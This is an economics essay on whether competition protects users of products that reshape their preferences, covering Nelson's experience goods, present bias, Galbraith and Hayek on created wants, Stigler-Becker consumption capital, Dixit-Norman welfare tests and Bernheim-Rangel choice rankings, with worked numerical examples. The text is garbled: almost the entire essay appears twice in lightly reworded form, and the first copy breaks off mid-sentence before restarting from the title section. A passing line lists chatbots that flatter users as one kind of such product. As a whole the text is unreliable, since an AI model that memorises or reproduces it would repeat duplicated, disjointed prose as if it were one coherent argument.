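# Can competition discipline products that reshape their users' preferences?

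## How competition disciplines a product, and what changes when use alters the user's judgement

Competition protects buyers mainly because they can leave. If a café serves bad coffee, customers compare it with what they could get elsewhere and some switch to the café next door. The owner then has to improve the coffee or close, and some customers return if it improves. No official needs to define good coffee, and the owner can respond to changes in sales without knowing customers' reasons.

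All of this assumes that drinking the coffee doesn't change the drinker's judgement. Economists usually start from that assumption. The conventional theory of demand assumes that consumers have fixed preferences and perfect information, and as Bagwell (2003) points out in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, such consumers would have no reason to respond to an advertisement.

A preference-shaping product is one whose use changes what the user later wants or how the user judges the product. Familiar examples are cigarettes, slot machines and social media feeds, and newer ones are chatbots that flatter their users or keep them company. A customer who stays with such a product may be satisfied with it or changed by it, and the seller's accounts don't show which. How far competition still protects that customer depends on what the product has changed.

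### Trial, reputation and repeat purchase

Many products are harder to judge than coffee, which is cheap to sample. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson divided goods by when a buyer can tell their quality, a distinction that Bagwell sets out in detail. A buyer can determine the quality of a search good, such as a coat in a shop, before paying, though this may take some effort. With an experience good, such as tinned tuna or a holiday resort, the buyer learns the quality only by using it.

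The seller of an experience good can fool each customer once, but doing so usually earns little. Suppose a firm spends 6 on advertising and discounts to win a new customer and earns 2 on every purchase. It loses 4 on a customer who buys once and never returns, and breaks even only at the third purchase. Profit therefore depends on repeat customers, and people buy again when they liked the product. Reputation makes a bad product lose sales faster, because disappointed buyers warn others who have not yet tried it. Nelson expected people to rely on friends and family for large purchases and on advertising for small, frequent ones.

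Nelson also thought that an advertisement with no facts in it could still help buyers. It reminds them of a past experience, and the reminder is worth most to a firm whose customers enjoyed that experience, so "brands which provide the highest utility have the greatest incentive to advertise." Buyers do not have to work this out. If they respond to advertising for any reason, the firms with the best offers gain most from it.

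Economists have identified weaknesses in this argument. Richard Schmalensee objected in 1978 that if bad products are cheaper to make, their sellers may gain more from each extra customer than the sellers of good ones. Dorothea Braithwaite had already observed in 1928 that consumers can be poor judges of quality and may be slow to leave an inferior product. For preference-shaping products, the most important weakness is the assumption that people buy again what they got the most out of. That assumption is safe enough for tuna. But if a product brings people back in some other way, the rest of Nelson's mechanism still works as he described, and the product people return to most earns the largest advertising budget and the widest reputation, whether or not they are glad they returned.

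### Four reasons why people use a product more

A person might open a free video app for ten minutes one Monday and, a month later, be watching for an hour every night. The firm sees a rise in engagement, which is measured use such as time spent, clicks and return visits. At least four things could explain the increase.

The person may have learnt about the quality of the app, which has good cookery lessons that they hadn't seen in the first ten minutes. People try products to learn this kind of thing, and competition works well in this case because a rival with better lessons can win the same person over by letting them try it.

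The person may instead have formed a habit, meaning that past use increases the desire for present use. Competition partly addresses this. People who expect to form a habit can consider that before they start, and firms then have to compete for them on that basis. Once the habit has formed, rivals can still undercut one another, but this makes the habit cheaper to keep up without weakening it.

Present bias works differently. It means giving extra weight to what happens now, so that people do not keep plans they made in advance. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, write the usual model as

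U_t = u(c_t) + β [δ u(c_{t+1}) + δ² u(c_{t+2}) + …],

where c_t is consumption at time t, and β and δ both lie between 0 and 1. The factor δ discounts each further period at a steady rate. The factor β marks down the whole future against the present moment, and it causes the trouble. Set δ at about 1 and β at one half, and suppose that an hour of video tonight is worth 6 and costs 8 in tiredness tomorrow. The day before, both amounts lie in the future, so the person halves both, compares 3 with 4, and decides to go to bed early. When the night comes, only the tiredness lies in the future. The comparison is now 6 against 4, and the person watches.

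When choosing at night, the user counts only half of tomorrow's tiredness. Economists call the ignored half an internality, a cost that people impose on their future selves without taking it into account. A naive user doesn't foresee this and expects to keep to the plan, but a sophisticated user does and may want a commitment device, a limit that people place on their own future choices, such as an app that locks at eleven. Competition could lead firms to offer such locks to sophisticated users. Naive users see no reason to pay for one, so firms that compete for their evenings cater to what they want at night.

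The last possibility is that using the product changes the user's standards. Suppose a month of watching quickly cut videos on an app has made ordinary films seem slow, and the user now sincerely rates the app above them. Competition is weakest here because rival firms must appeal to the user's current standards, which the product has changed. A rival that would have perfectly suited the user's earlier standards can no longer win by meeting them.

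Some rough tests could help distinguish learning, habit, present bias and changed standards. If a newcomer hears an honest account from a long-time user and reaches the same view, the long-time user has probably learnt something. A habit should weaken after a few weeks away. Present bias shows up as a gap between what people choose for tonight and what they choose for next Thursday. Changed standards could persist through all three tests. None of the tests is conclusive. A few weeks away might also restore the user's old standards, for example, and a real product can easily produce all four effects at once.

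### A worked example

Suppose a user can choose between a mild service and a shaping one. At first, the user expects that, after any subscription costs, the mild service would be worth 10 as their regular service for the coming year and the shaping one 6. But the shaping service is free to open, and the user tries it out of curiosity, intending to return to the mild one.

| | Mild service | Shaping service | Value of moving to the mild service | Outcome |
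|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 10 | 6 | 10 | User prefers the mild service, samples the other |
| After a month | 3 | 8 | 3 | User stays with the shaping service |
| After a month, variant with a switching cost of 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 − 3 = 2 | User stays with the shaping service |

In the main case the user's two judgements disagree. The advance judgement, made before use had its effect, favours the mild service by 4. The later judgement favours the shaping service by 5. Before the trial, the shaping firm would have had to offer a bonus of more than 4 to win this user for the year. A month later, the mild firm would have to offer more than 5 to get the user back. The free month therefore moved the user's judgement by 9 in the shaping firm's favour, without anyone lying.

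The drop from 10 to 8 means very little as a measure of the user's loss, because the 10 comes from the old standards and the 8 from the new ones, and the user never held both sets of standards at once.

The variant avoids this puzzle because the user prefers the mild service both before the trial, by 10 to 6, and afterwards, by 5 to 4. The user stays because of a switching cost, which is whatever a user loses by moving to a rival, in money, effort, data or relationships. Here it is 3, so leaving yields 2 and staying yields 4. In this case, an observer can't tell from retention whether the user approves of the service. Ordinary competition might still solve the problem, since a mild firm could win the user by covering a little over 2 of the switching cost. A firm can do that with a cash bonus, but it can do little if the cost is losing contact with friends who remain on the old service.

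Present bias lets even small switching costs keep users in place. If the switching cost were only 0.8, a user without present bias would move for a future gain of 1. A user whose β is one half values that gain at 0.5, which is less than the immediate cost, and so puts off the move.

### Galbraith and Hayek on wants that producers create

The main case in the table raises an old dispute about whether a want still counts if the product created it. The best-known version comes from the economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958), who imagined a man whom demons assail every morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash, in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*. If the man had done nothing to bring the demons on, there would be every reason to help him find the goods. But if he had cultivated them himself, and each effort to satisfy them stirred them up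 further, he might wonder whether "the solution lay with more goods or fewer demons". Galbraith argued that when an economy creates wants in the course of satisfying them, satisfying those wants does not prove that the economy is useful.

Friedrich Hayek's reply, *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961), granted the premise but argued that nothing followed from it. Hayek argued that, apart from food, shelter and sex, people learn nearly all their wants from those around them. Nobody would want Jane Austen's novels if she had not written them. If a want counted for little because production had created it, then literature, music and painting would also count for little, and a teacher who gave pupils a taste for poetry would have done them no service.

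This seems right, though incomplete, and it rules out one weak argument against preference-shaping products. Liking a product more after using it is no evidence of harm, since the same happens with good novels.

Hayek's other argument is more useful for judging competition. He wrote that no single producer can determine what people want. All producers try to, and their "joint but uncoordinated efforts" make up one part of the consumer's surroundings. If one producer did influence someone, the example of other people would soon offset the effect. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want.

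So the reply depends partly on how much influence one seller has, and the evidence from ordinary advertising is mixed. Bagwell describes a 1964 study in which Lester Telser compared food, soap and cosmetics and found that market shares were less stable where firms advertised more heavily. That fits Hayek, since advertising evidently did not stop customers from switching. William Comanor and Thomas Wilson studied 41 consumer-goods industries and found higher profits in those that spent a larger share of sales on advertising, which suggests that it did protect some firms from competition. But profitable firms may simply advertise more, so this result is not conclusive either.

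Both studies concern messages that reach people from outside, alongside messages from everyone else. A product that influences one person through an hour of use each day faces less competition from other influences during that time. It comes closer to the situation in which Hayek granted that Galbraith would have a point, though how much closer has to be studied product by product.

### Stable tastes and consumption capital

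George Stigler and Gary Becker (1977) argued that the problem does not require tastes to change. They held that people's tastes are stable over time and much alike, while the goods and time needed to satisfy them change. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* treats a household as combining goods, time and skill to produce the things it cares about, such as music appreciation. Someone who has listened to a lot of good music has built up "consumption capital" and gets more appreciation from each further hour. Appreciation now takes less time and fewer goods to produce, so the person consumes more of it with the same tastes as before.

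They write the stock at time j as S_j = h(M_{j−1}, M_{j−2}, …, E_j), where M is past consumption and E is education and other skills. An addiction is "beneficial" if more past consumption raises the stock and "harmful" if it lowers the stock. Heroin is their example of a harmful addiction. Each use reduces the person's capacity for euphoria, so the same euphoria takes more heroin. If the person's demand for euphoria hardly falls in response, heroin use rises while euphoria declines.

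In the worked example, a Stigler-Becker user has run down the capital that made the mild service enjoyable and built up the capital that suits the shaping one. The 3 and the 8 then need not reflect new standards. A user who had known all this in advance would have made one judgement covering the whole year, and no later judgement would conflict with it. Stigler and Becker explicitly conclude that someone who accurately foresees the damage from heroin and takes it anyway is better off than if others had prevented it.

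Stigler and Becker's theory shifts the question from which tastes are the real ones to whether users accurately foresaw what the product would do. An investigator can at least try to find that out, but the theory does not show that users did foresee it. Stigler and Becker also said that the stability of tastes cannot be proved directly. They recommended assuming it because the assumption keeps economists looking for explanations. David Kreps has since argued the opposite in *Arguing About Tastes*, which urges economists to drop the assumption of fixed preferences and study how context and experience form them.

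Stigler and Becker, two strong defenders of markets, describe a case in which competition increases a firm's incentive to influence its customers. They suppose that a household gets an amount Z = g(A)·x of something it cares about, such as prestige, from x units of a product whose maker advertises at level A. More advertising raises g because the household comes to believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that each unit delivers more. Its beliefs can therefore be quite wrong even though its tastes are stable. The firm's gain from a further advertisement is proportional to 1 − 1/e, where e measures how readily buyers turn to other sources of prestige when the price of the prestige this firm supplies rises. An advertisement that would bring in 100 if the price of prestige stayed the same brings in 50 when e is 2 and 90 when e is 10. Firms therefore gain more from influencing buyers' beliefs when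 the market for prestige is more competitive. Stigler and Becker note that this assumes firms in competitive markets can differentiate their products as easily as firms elsewhere, and the result may fail if they cannot.

### Testing by old and new tastes together

One way round the dispute is to judge by both sets of tastes and see whether the answers differ. Dixit and Norman (1976), in *Advertising and Welfare*, did this for advertising that changes what people want. Bagwell sets out the reasoning for a firm with a monopoly. Suppose that a little more advertising raises demand and lets the firm put up its price. The change in total welfare, counting the firm's profit as well as the buyers' interests, is approximately

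ΔW ≈ ΔΠ − D·ΔP,

where ΔΠ is the change in profit after paying for the advertising, D is the number of units people were already buying, and ΔP is the price rise. Say the firm sells 1,000 units, raises the price by 0.10 and ends up with 60 more in profit. It has collected 100 extra on units that people would have bought anyway. That 100 is a transfer from buyers to the firm and creates nothing, so welfare has changed by 60 − 100 = −40.

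The formula is the same for old and new tastes because they differ only in the value they give the few additional units, and that difference is negligible for a small change in advertising. A profit-maximising firm advertises until the last bit adds nothing to profit. At that point ΔΠ is zero and only the loss remains, so the firm is advertising too much by either standard. Dixit and Norman also studied markets with several competing firms, and found a stronger case there than under monopoly that firms advertise too much.

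The result depends on advertising raising prices, and the evidence that it does is mixed. It also leaves out any extra enjoyment that the advertising gives people from units they already bought, which someone who values a famous brand's prestige would want counted. Finally, it treats all buyers as one person. Shapiro (1980), in *Advertising and Welfare*, pointed out that the people who bought the product before the advertising may not be those who value it most afterwards. Dixit and Norman miss the gain from getting the product to the people who now value it most.

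The formula does not directly help with a free app, because D·ΔP is zero when the price stays at zero. The procedure still applies. We can judge the outcome by the user's advance judgement and by their later one, holding each fixed for the whole comparison, and we need to argue about which should prevail only if they conflict.

The buyer's old and new tastes need not conflict, even when persuasion has worked perfectly. Steedman (2011), in *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics*, describes two traders, one of whom uses up some of their own goods to make the other keener on what they sell. Suppose there are 100 units of each of two goods, and each trader would end up with 50 of each without persuasion. If the seller uses up 5 of each on persuasion, gets a better price and finishes with 52 of each, the buyer is left with 43 of each. The buyer is then worse off by both the old tastes and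 the new ones, because they have less of both goods. Steedman grants that the buyer could finish with more of one good and less of the other, and then the two sets of tastes might disagree.

### Choices that conflict

Bernheim and Rangel offer a general rule for such cases: a person unambiguously chooses x over y if they never pick y when x is available, in any choice situation that counts as evidence. These situations can offer the same options but differ in ways that affect behaviour, such as which option is the default or when the person chooses. If the person's choices between x and y conflict, the rule leaves the two unranked. They prove that the resulting rankings are never circular, and that no other rule can draw finer distinctions without overruling something the person chose.

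In the main case above, the rule ranks neither service as unambiguously better, because the user picks the mild service before the trial and the shaping one after it. In the variant, the rule ranks the mild service higher, because the user would pick it at both times if moving involved no loss. The user's decision to stay is consistent with this ranking, since the alternative to staying was the mild service minus 3, not the mild service itself.

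Bernheim and Rangel are honest in giving no answer in the main case, but that is little help to anyone who has to decide what to do. They allow an analyst to break ties by setting some choices aside, and they fairly describe both sides of the disagreement over which choices to trust. Some people trust the choice made at a distance, because it is free of momentary temptation. Others trust the choice made at the time, because they think people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Asking the person to pick between the two choices does not help, because that decision also has to be made at some particular time.

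Bernheim and Rangel are more willing to discount a choice when the person has misunderstood the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step off the kerb after looking left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. The visitors want to cross safely, so their choice does not reflect their preference. Bernheim and Rangel call a choice a mistake only if the person was probably failing to process available information and the person's own choices in better conditions contradict it. They count choices driven by cravings that drug cues set off as mistakes, and suggest using what addicts choose when they can commit themselves in advance as a guide.

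Measured wellbeing, a seemingly simpler test, has serious conceptual difficulties according to Bernheim, who nonetheless finds the idea intuitively appealing. Preference-shaping products add another difficulty, since a product that changes how people judge may also change how they answer a wellbeing questionnaire.

### The charge of paternalism

Siding with the advance judgement is open to a serious objection. The user in the main case is an adult who has tried both services and prefers the shaping one, so telling that user that last month's preference is the true one looks paternalistic. Critics of created wants also seem to exempt their own wants from the criticism. Hayek thought Galbraith's argument would license coercion to make people spend their income on purposes Galbraith approved of.

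Respecting the later judgement also overrules an adult, the one who preferred the mild service by 10 to 6 until a firm changed that preference with a free month. The objection therefore applies to overruling either judgement. The two cases still differ, because the person with the later judgement is the one who exists now and would have to live under the restriction.

A better reply, I would not say for every case, comes from noticing how many measures overrule nobody.

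## How competition disciplines a product, and what changes when use alters the user's judgement

Competition protects buyers mainly because they can leave. If a café serves bad coffee, customers compare it with what they could get elsewhere and some switch to the café next door, so the owner has to improve the coffee or close. Some customers come back when it improves. No official needs to define good coffee, and the owner can respond to falling sales without knowing why each customer left.

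All of this assumes that drinking the coffee doesn't change the drinker's judgement. Economists usually start from that assumption. Bagwell (2003) points out in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* that if consumers had fixed preferences and perfect information, as the conventional theory of demand assumes, they would have no reason to respond to advertising.

Using a preference-shaping product changes what the user later wants or how they judge the product. Cigarettes, slot machines and social media feeds are familiar examples, and chatbots that flatter their users or keep them company are newer ones. A customer may stay with such a product because it satisfies them or because it has changed them, and the seller's accounts look the same in both cases. How much competition still protects that customer depends on what has changed.

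### Trial, reputation and repeat purchase

Coffee is cheap to sample and easy to judge, but many products are harder to assess. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson divided goods by when a buyer can tell their quality, a distinction that Bagwell sets out in detail. A buyer can determine the quality of a search good, such as a coat in a shop, before paying, though this may take some effort. A buyer learns the quality of an experience good, such as tinned tuna or a holiday resort, only by using it.

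The seller of an experience good can fool each customer once, but usually makes little money that way. Suppose a firm spends 6 on advertising and discounts to win a new customer and earns 2 on every purchase. It loses 4 on a customer who buys only once, and breaks even only at the third purchase. Profit therefore depends on repeat customers, who come back because they liked the product. Disappointed buyers also warn people who have not yet tried it, so a bad product loses sales faster. Nelson expected people to rely on friends and family for large purchases and on advertising for small, frequent ones.

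Nelson also thought that an advertisement without facts could still help buyers. It reminds them of a past experience, and the reminder is worth most to a firm whose customers enjoyed that experience. So, in Nelson's words, "brands which provide the highest utility have the greatest incentive to advertise." Buyers do not have to understand this reasoning, because if they respond to advertising for whatever reason, the firms with the best offers gain most from it.

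Economists have objected to Nelson's argument. Richard Schmalensee pointed out in 1978 that if bad products are cheaper to make, their sellers may gain more from each extra customer than the sellers of good ones. Braithwaite, writing about advertising in 1928, had already observed that consumers can be poor judges of quality and may keep buying an inferior product. For preference-shaping products, the most important weakness is the assumption that people buy again what they got the most out of. That assumption is reasonable for tuna. But if a product brings people back for some other reason, the process Nelson described still gives the product with the most repeat customers the largest advertising budget and the widest reputation, whether or not those customers are glad they returned.

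### Four reasons why people use a product more

Someone might open a free video app for ten minutes one Monday and, a month later, be watching for an hour every night. The firm would see a rise in engagement, which is measured use such as time spent, clicks and return visits. At least four things could explain that rise.

The person may have learnt that the app has good cookery lessons, which they had not seen in the first ten minutes. People try products to find out such things. Competition works well in this case, because a rival with better lessons can win the same person over by letting them try those lessons.

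Or the person may have formed a habit, meaning that past use increases their desire to use the product now. Competition can partly deal with habits, because people who foresee one can weigh it before they start, and firms then have to compete for customers who are taking it into account. After the habit has formed, rivals can still undercut one another, but lower prices only make the habit cheaper to keep up and don't weaken it.

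Present bias works differently. It means giving extra weight to what happens now, so that people do not keep plans they made in advance. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, write the usual model as

U_t = u(c_t) + β [δ u(c_{t+1}) + δ² u(c_{t+2}) + …],

where c_t is consumption at time t, and β and δ both lie between 0 and 1. The factor δ discounts each further period at a steady rate. The factor β marks down the whole future against the present moment, and it causes the trouble. Set δ at about 1 and β at one half, and suppose that an hour of video tonight is worth 6 and costs 8 in tiredness tomorrow. The day before, both amounts lie in the future, so the person halves both, compares 3 with 4, and decides to go to bed early. When the night comes, only the tiredness lies in the future. The comparison is now 6 against 4, and the person watches.

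When deciding at night, the user ignores half of tomorrow's tiredness. Economists call this an internality, a cost that people impose on their future selves and ignore when they choose. A naive user expects to keep to the plan. A sophisticated user foresees the problem and may want a commitment device, a limit on their own future choices, such as an app that locks at eleven. Competing firms could supply that lock to sophisticated users. Naive users see no reason to pay for it, and firms competing for their evenings cater to what they want at night rather than what they planned.

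The last possibility is that using the product changes the standards by which the user judges. For example, after a month of watching quick-cut videos on an app, a person may find ordinary films slow and sincerely rate the app above them. Competition is weakest in this case because firms compete for users' current approval, and the product has changed what this user approves of. Even a rival that perfectly met the user's earlier standards could not win the user over by meeting them.

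Some rough tests could tell these four effects apart. If a newcomer hears an honest account from a long-time user and comes to share their view, the long-time user has probably learnt something. A habit should weaken after a few weeks away. Present bias appears as a gap between what people choose for tonight and what they choose for next Thursday. Changed standards could show none of these signs. The tests aren't conclusive, because a few weeks away might also bring back the old standards, and a real product can easily produce all four effects at once.

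### A worked example

Suppose a user can choose between a mild service and a shaping one. At first, the user expects regular use over the coming year to be worth 10 with the mild service and 6 with the shaping one, after subtracting any subscription fee. The shaping service is free, so the user tries it out of curiosity, intending to go back to the mild one.

| | Mild service | Shaping service | Value of choosing the mild service | Outcome |
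|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 10 | 6 | 10 | User prefers the mild service, samples the other |
| After a month | 3 | 8 | 3 | User stays with the shaping service |
| After a month, variant with a switching cost of 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 − 3 = 2 | User stays with the shaping service |

In the main case, the user's advance judgement, made before use had its effect, favours the mild service by 4, but the later judgement favours the shaping service by 5. Before the trial, the shaping firm would have needed to offer a bonus of more than 4 to win the user for the year. A month later, the mild firm would need to offer more than 5 to get the user back. The free month shifted the user's judgement by 9 towards the shaping service without anyone lying.

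The difference between 10 and 8 is a very poor measure of what the user has lost, because the 10 comes from the old standards and the 8 from the new ones, and the user never held both sets of standards at once.

The variant has no such puzzle, because the user prefers the mild service both before the trial, by 10 to 6, and after it, by 5 to 4. The user stays with the old service because of a switching cost, which is whatever a user loses by moving to a rival, in money, effort, data or relationships. Here it is 3, so leaving yields 2 and staying yields 4. An observer therefore cannot infer approval from retention in this case. Ordinary rivalry might still solve the problem, since a firm offering the mild service would win the user by offsetting a little over 2 of the switching cost. A firm can do that with a cash bonus, but it can do little if the loss consists of friends who remain on the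 old service.

Present bias can keep users from switching even when switching costs are small. If switching cost only 0.8, a user without present bias would switch for a future gain of 1. A user whose β is one half would value that gain at 0.5, less than the immediate cost of 0.8, and would put off switching.

### Galbraith and Hayek on wants that producers create

The main case raises an old dispute about whether a want still counts if the product created it. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith gave the problem its best-known form in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958). He imagined a man whom demons assail every morning with a passion for silk shirts, or kitchenware, or orange squash. If the demons came on their own, there would be every reason to help him find the goods. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and each effort to satisfy them stirred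 them up further, he might wonder whether "the solution lay with more goods or fewer demons". If an economy creates wants as it satisfies them, its defenders cannot cite the satisfaction as proof of its usefulness.

In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, Friedrich Hayek (1961) accepted that production creates wants but denied that anything follows about their importance. He argued that, apart from food, shelter and sex, people learn nearly all their wants from those around them. Nobody would feel a need for Jane Austen's novels if she hadn't written them. If wants were unimportant because production created them, then literature, music and painting would be unimportant too, and a teacher who gave pupils a taste for poetry would have done them no good.

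This seems right, though incomplete, and it rules out a careless argument against preference-shaping products. If someone likes a product more after using it, that is not evidence of harm, since the same thing happens with good novels.

Hayek's other argument is more useful for judging competition. Hayek wrote that no single producer can determine what people want. Every producer tries to, and their "joint but uncoordinated efforts" make up one part of the consumer's surroundings. If one producer did influence somebody, the example of other people would soon offset the effect. But Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want.

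So the reply depends partly on how much influence one seller has, and the evidence from ordinary advertising is mixed. Bagwell describes a 1964 study in which Lester Telser compared food, soap and cosmetics and found that market shares were less stable where firms advertised more heavily. That fits Hayek's view, since persuasion evidently did not keep customers from switching. William Comanor and Thomas Wilson looked at 41 consumer-goods industries and found higher profits where advertising was heavier relative to sales, which suggests that advertising sheltered some firms from rivals. But profitable firms may simply advertise more, so this result does not settle the question either.

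Both studies concern messages that reach people from outside, alongside everyone else's messages. A product that influences a person through an hour of daily use faces fewer competing influences during that time. This is closer to the situation in which Hayek conceded that Galbraith would have a point, but how much closer has to be determined for each product.

### Stable tastes and consumption capital

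George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that such behaviour can be explained without assuming that tastes change. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), they treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, while the goods and time needed to satisfy them vary. They model a household as a small factory that combines goods, time and skill to produce the things its members care about, such as music appreciation. Someone who has listened to a lot of good music has built up a stock of what they call consumption capital, and gets more appreciation out of each further hour. Because appreciation now takes less time and fewer goods to produce, the person consumes more of it, even though their tastes haven't changed.

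They write the stock at time j as S_j = h(M_{j−1}, M_{j−2}, …, E_j), where M is past consumption and E is education and other skills. They call an addiction "beneficial" if more past consumption raises the stock and "harmful" if it lowers it. Heroin is their example of a harmful addiction. Each use reduces the person's capacity for euphoria, so producing the same amount takes more heroin. If the person's demand for euphoria hardly falls as it becomes harder to produce, heroin use rises even as the euphoria decreases.

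In the worked example, a Stigler-Becker user has run down the capital that made the mild service enjoyable and built up the capital that suits the shaping one, so the 3 and the 8 need not reflect new standards. A user who had foreseen this would have made one judgement covering the whole year, with no later judgement to contradict it. Stigler and Becker explicitly conclude that someone who accurately foresees the damage from heroin and takes it anyway is better off than if others had stopped them.

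Much depends on the word "accurately". Their theory shifts the argument from which tastes are the real ones to whether users foresaw what the product would do. An investigator can at least try to find that out, but the theory does not show that users did foresee it. Stigler and Becker conceded that the stability of tastes cannot be proved directly, and recommended assuming it because the assumption keeps economists looking for explanations. In *Arguing About Tastes*, David Kreps argues instead that economists should stop assuming fixed preferences and study how context and experience form preferences.

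Stigler and Becker, both strong defenders of markets, describe a case in which competition increases a firm's incentive to influence its customers. They suppose that a household gets an amount Z = g(A)·x of what it cares about, such as prestige, from x units of a product whose maker advertises at level A. More advertising raises g because the household comes to believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that each unit delivers more, so its beliefs can be wrong even though its tastes are stable. The firm's gain from a further advertisement is then proportional to 1 − 1/e, where e measures how readily buyers turn to other sources of prestige when its price rises. An advertisement that would bring in 100 if the price of prestige stayed the same brings in 50 when e is 2 and 90 when e is 10. The firm therefore gains more from influencing buyers' beliefs when the market for prestige is more competitive.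 Stigler and Becker note that this assumes firms in competitive markets can differentiate their products as easily as firms elsewhere, and the result may fail if they cannot.

### Testing by old and new tastes together

One way round the dispute is to judge by both sets of tastes and see whether the answers differ. Dixit and Norman (1976), in *Advertising and Welfare*, did this for advertising that changes what people want. Bagwell sets out the reasoning for a firm with a monopoly. Suppose that a little more advertising raises demand and lets the firm put up its price. The change in total welfare, counting the firm's profit as well as the buyers' interests, is approximately

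ΔW ≈ ΔΠ − D·ΔP,

where ΔΠ is the change in profit after paying for the advertising, D is the number of units people were already buying, and ΔP is the price rise. Say the firm sells 1,000 units, raises the price by 0.10 and ends up with 60 more in profit. It has collected 100 extra on units that people would have bought anyway. That 100 is a transfer from buyers to the firm and creates nothing, so welfare has changed by 60 − 100 = −40.

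The formula is the same for old tastes and new ones. The few additional units are worth different amounts under each, but for a small change in advertising that difference is negligible. A firm that maximises profit keeps advertising until the last bit adds nothing to profit. At that point ΔΠ is zero and only the loss remains, so the firm is advertising too much by either standard. Dixit and Norman also studied markets with several competing firms, and found the case that firms advertise too much stronger there than under monopoly.

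Dixit and Norman's result holds only if advertising raises prices, and the evidence that it does is mixed. It also leaves out any extra enjoyment that advertising gives people from units they had already bought, which someone who values a famous brand's prestige would want to count. And it treats all buyers as one person. Shapiro (1980) pointed out in *Advertising and Welfare* that the people who bought the product before the advertising may not be the ones who value it most afterwards. Dixit and Norman miss the gain from getting the product to the people who now value it most.

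The formula doesn't directly help with a free app, because D·ΔP is zero when the price stays at zero. The procedure still applies. An analyst can assess the outcome by the user's advance judgement and then by the later one, holding each fixed for the whole comparison, and needs to argue about which should prevail only if they conflict.

Judgements based on the buyer's old and new tastes can agree, even when persuasion has worked perfectly. Steedman (2011), in *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics*, describes a seller who uses up some goods to make a buyer keener on what the seller offers. For example, suppose there are 100 units each of two goods, and without persuasion each trader ends up with 50 of both. The seller now uses up 5 of each on persuasion, gets a better price, and finishes with 52 of each. The buyer is left with 43 of each, which is worse by both the old tastes and the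 new ones. Steedman grants that the buyer could instead finish with more of one good and less of the other, and might then be better off by one set of tastes and worse off by the other.

### Choices that conflict

Under Bernheim and Rangel's general rule for such situations, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if they never pick y when x is available, in any choice situation that counts as evidence. Those situations can differ in ways that affect behaviour without changing what is on offer, such as the default option or the moment of choosing. If the person's choices conflict across situations, the rule does not rank the two options. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the resulting rankings never form a cycle, and that no other rule can rank more pairs of options without contradicting one of the person's choices.

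The rule gives no answer in the main case of the worked example. The user picks the mild service before the trial and the shaping service after it, so neither is unambiguously better. In the variant, the user would pick the mild service both before and after the trial if moving cost nothing, so the mild service is better under the rule. The user's decision to stay with the shaping service does not contradict this, because the alternative was the mild service minus the moving cost of 3, not the mild service itself.

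Leaving the main case unanswered is honest but gives little help to anyone who has to decide what to do. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to break ties by setting some choices aside, and they fairly describe two views about which choices to keep. Some people trust the choice made in advance because it escapes the pull of the moment, while others trust the choice made at the time because they think people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Asking the person which choice should count does not help, because they also have to answer at some particular time.

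Bernheim and Rangel are more willing to disregard a choice when the person has misunderstood the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping off the kerb, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that these visitors want to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel call a choice a mistake only if the person was failing to process available information and the person's own choices in better conditions contradict it. They include drug use in the presence of cues that trigger it, and suggest taking guidance from what addicts choose when they can commit themselves in advance.

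Bernheim sees serious conceptual difficulties in using measured wellbeing as the standard, though he finds the idea intuitively appealing. Preference-shaping products add another difficulty, because a product that changes how people judge may also change how they answer a wellbeing questionnaire.

### The charge of paternalism

Anyone who sides with the advance judgement has to answer a serious objection. The user in the main case is an adult who knows from experience what the shaping service is like and prefers it. Telling that user that last month's preference is the true one looks like plain paternalism. Hayek saw this danger in Galbraith's argument, which he took as an attempt to justify coercing people into spending their income on purposes Galbraith approved of.

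Respecting the later judgement also overrules somebody. The person who preferred the mild service by 10 to 6 was an adult with views too, and a free month reversed them. Either choice therefore overrules someone, but the person with the later judgement is the one who exists now and would have to live under any restriction.

A better reply is that many measures overrule nobody. A warning before the trial informs the user's advance judgement and leaves the decision with them. A commitment device that people can take or refuse also leaves the decision with them, and it helps them act on their advance judgement. In the variant, cutting the switching cost from 3 to below 1 lets the user do what both judgements favour.

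The remaining case is an informed adult who is free to leave, has misunderstood nothing, and now likes a product they would once have turned down. Bernheim and Rangel give no grounds for calling this a mistake. They also ask analysts who exclude a choice to say so and to show how including it would change the conclusion, which is a fair safeguard against discarding inconvenient choices. Overriding a choice like this would require a further reason. Evidence that most users regret the change after some time away might be one. The user's youth might be another, since Bernheim and Rangel regard young children's decisions as suspect from the start. Without such a reason, the objection that intervention is paternalistic still holds.

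### The four conditions

Assessing competition does not require settling which of the user's judgements is the true one. Rivalry between firms protects the users of a preference-shaping product to the extent that four conditions hold: users foresee how use will change them (foresight), can still recognise harm after the change (recognition), can leave (exit), and reward a rival that offers a gentler product (reward).

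Foresight can protect a user before the trial begins. A user who knew that a free month would turn the mild service's lead of 4 into a lead of 5 for the other service could decline the month. If foresight fails, protection afterwards requires that the user both see a reason to leave and be able to do so. In the main case, the user can leave at any time but sees no reason to, while in the variant, the user sees the reason but switching is too burdensome.

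In both situations, firms have to gain something by offering a gentle design. Suppose a shaping design earns 8 per user and a gentle one earns 5. A firm with 100 users that switches to the gentle design then needs 160 to earn what it did before. If only 20 users in every 100 are sophisticated enough to look for the gentle version, competition may provide it to those 20 and leave the other 80 with the shaping one.

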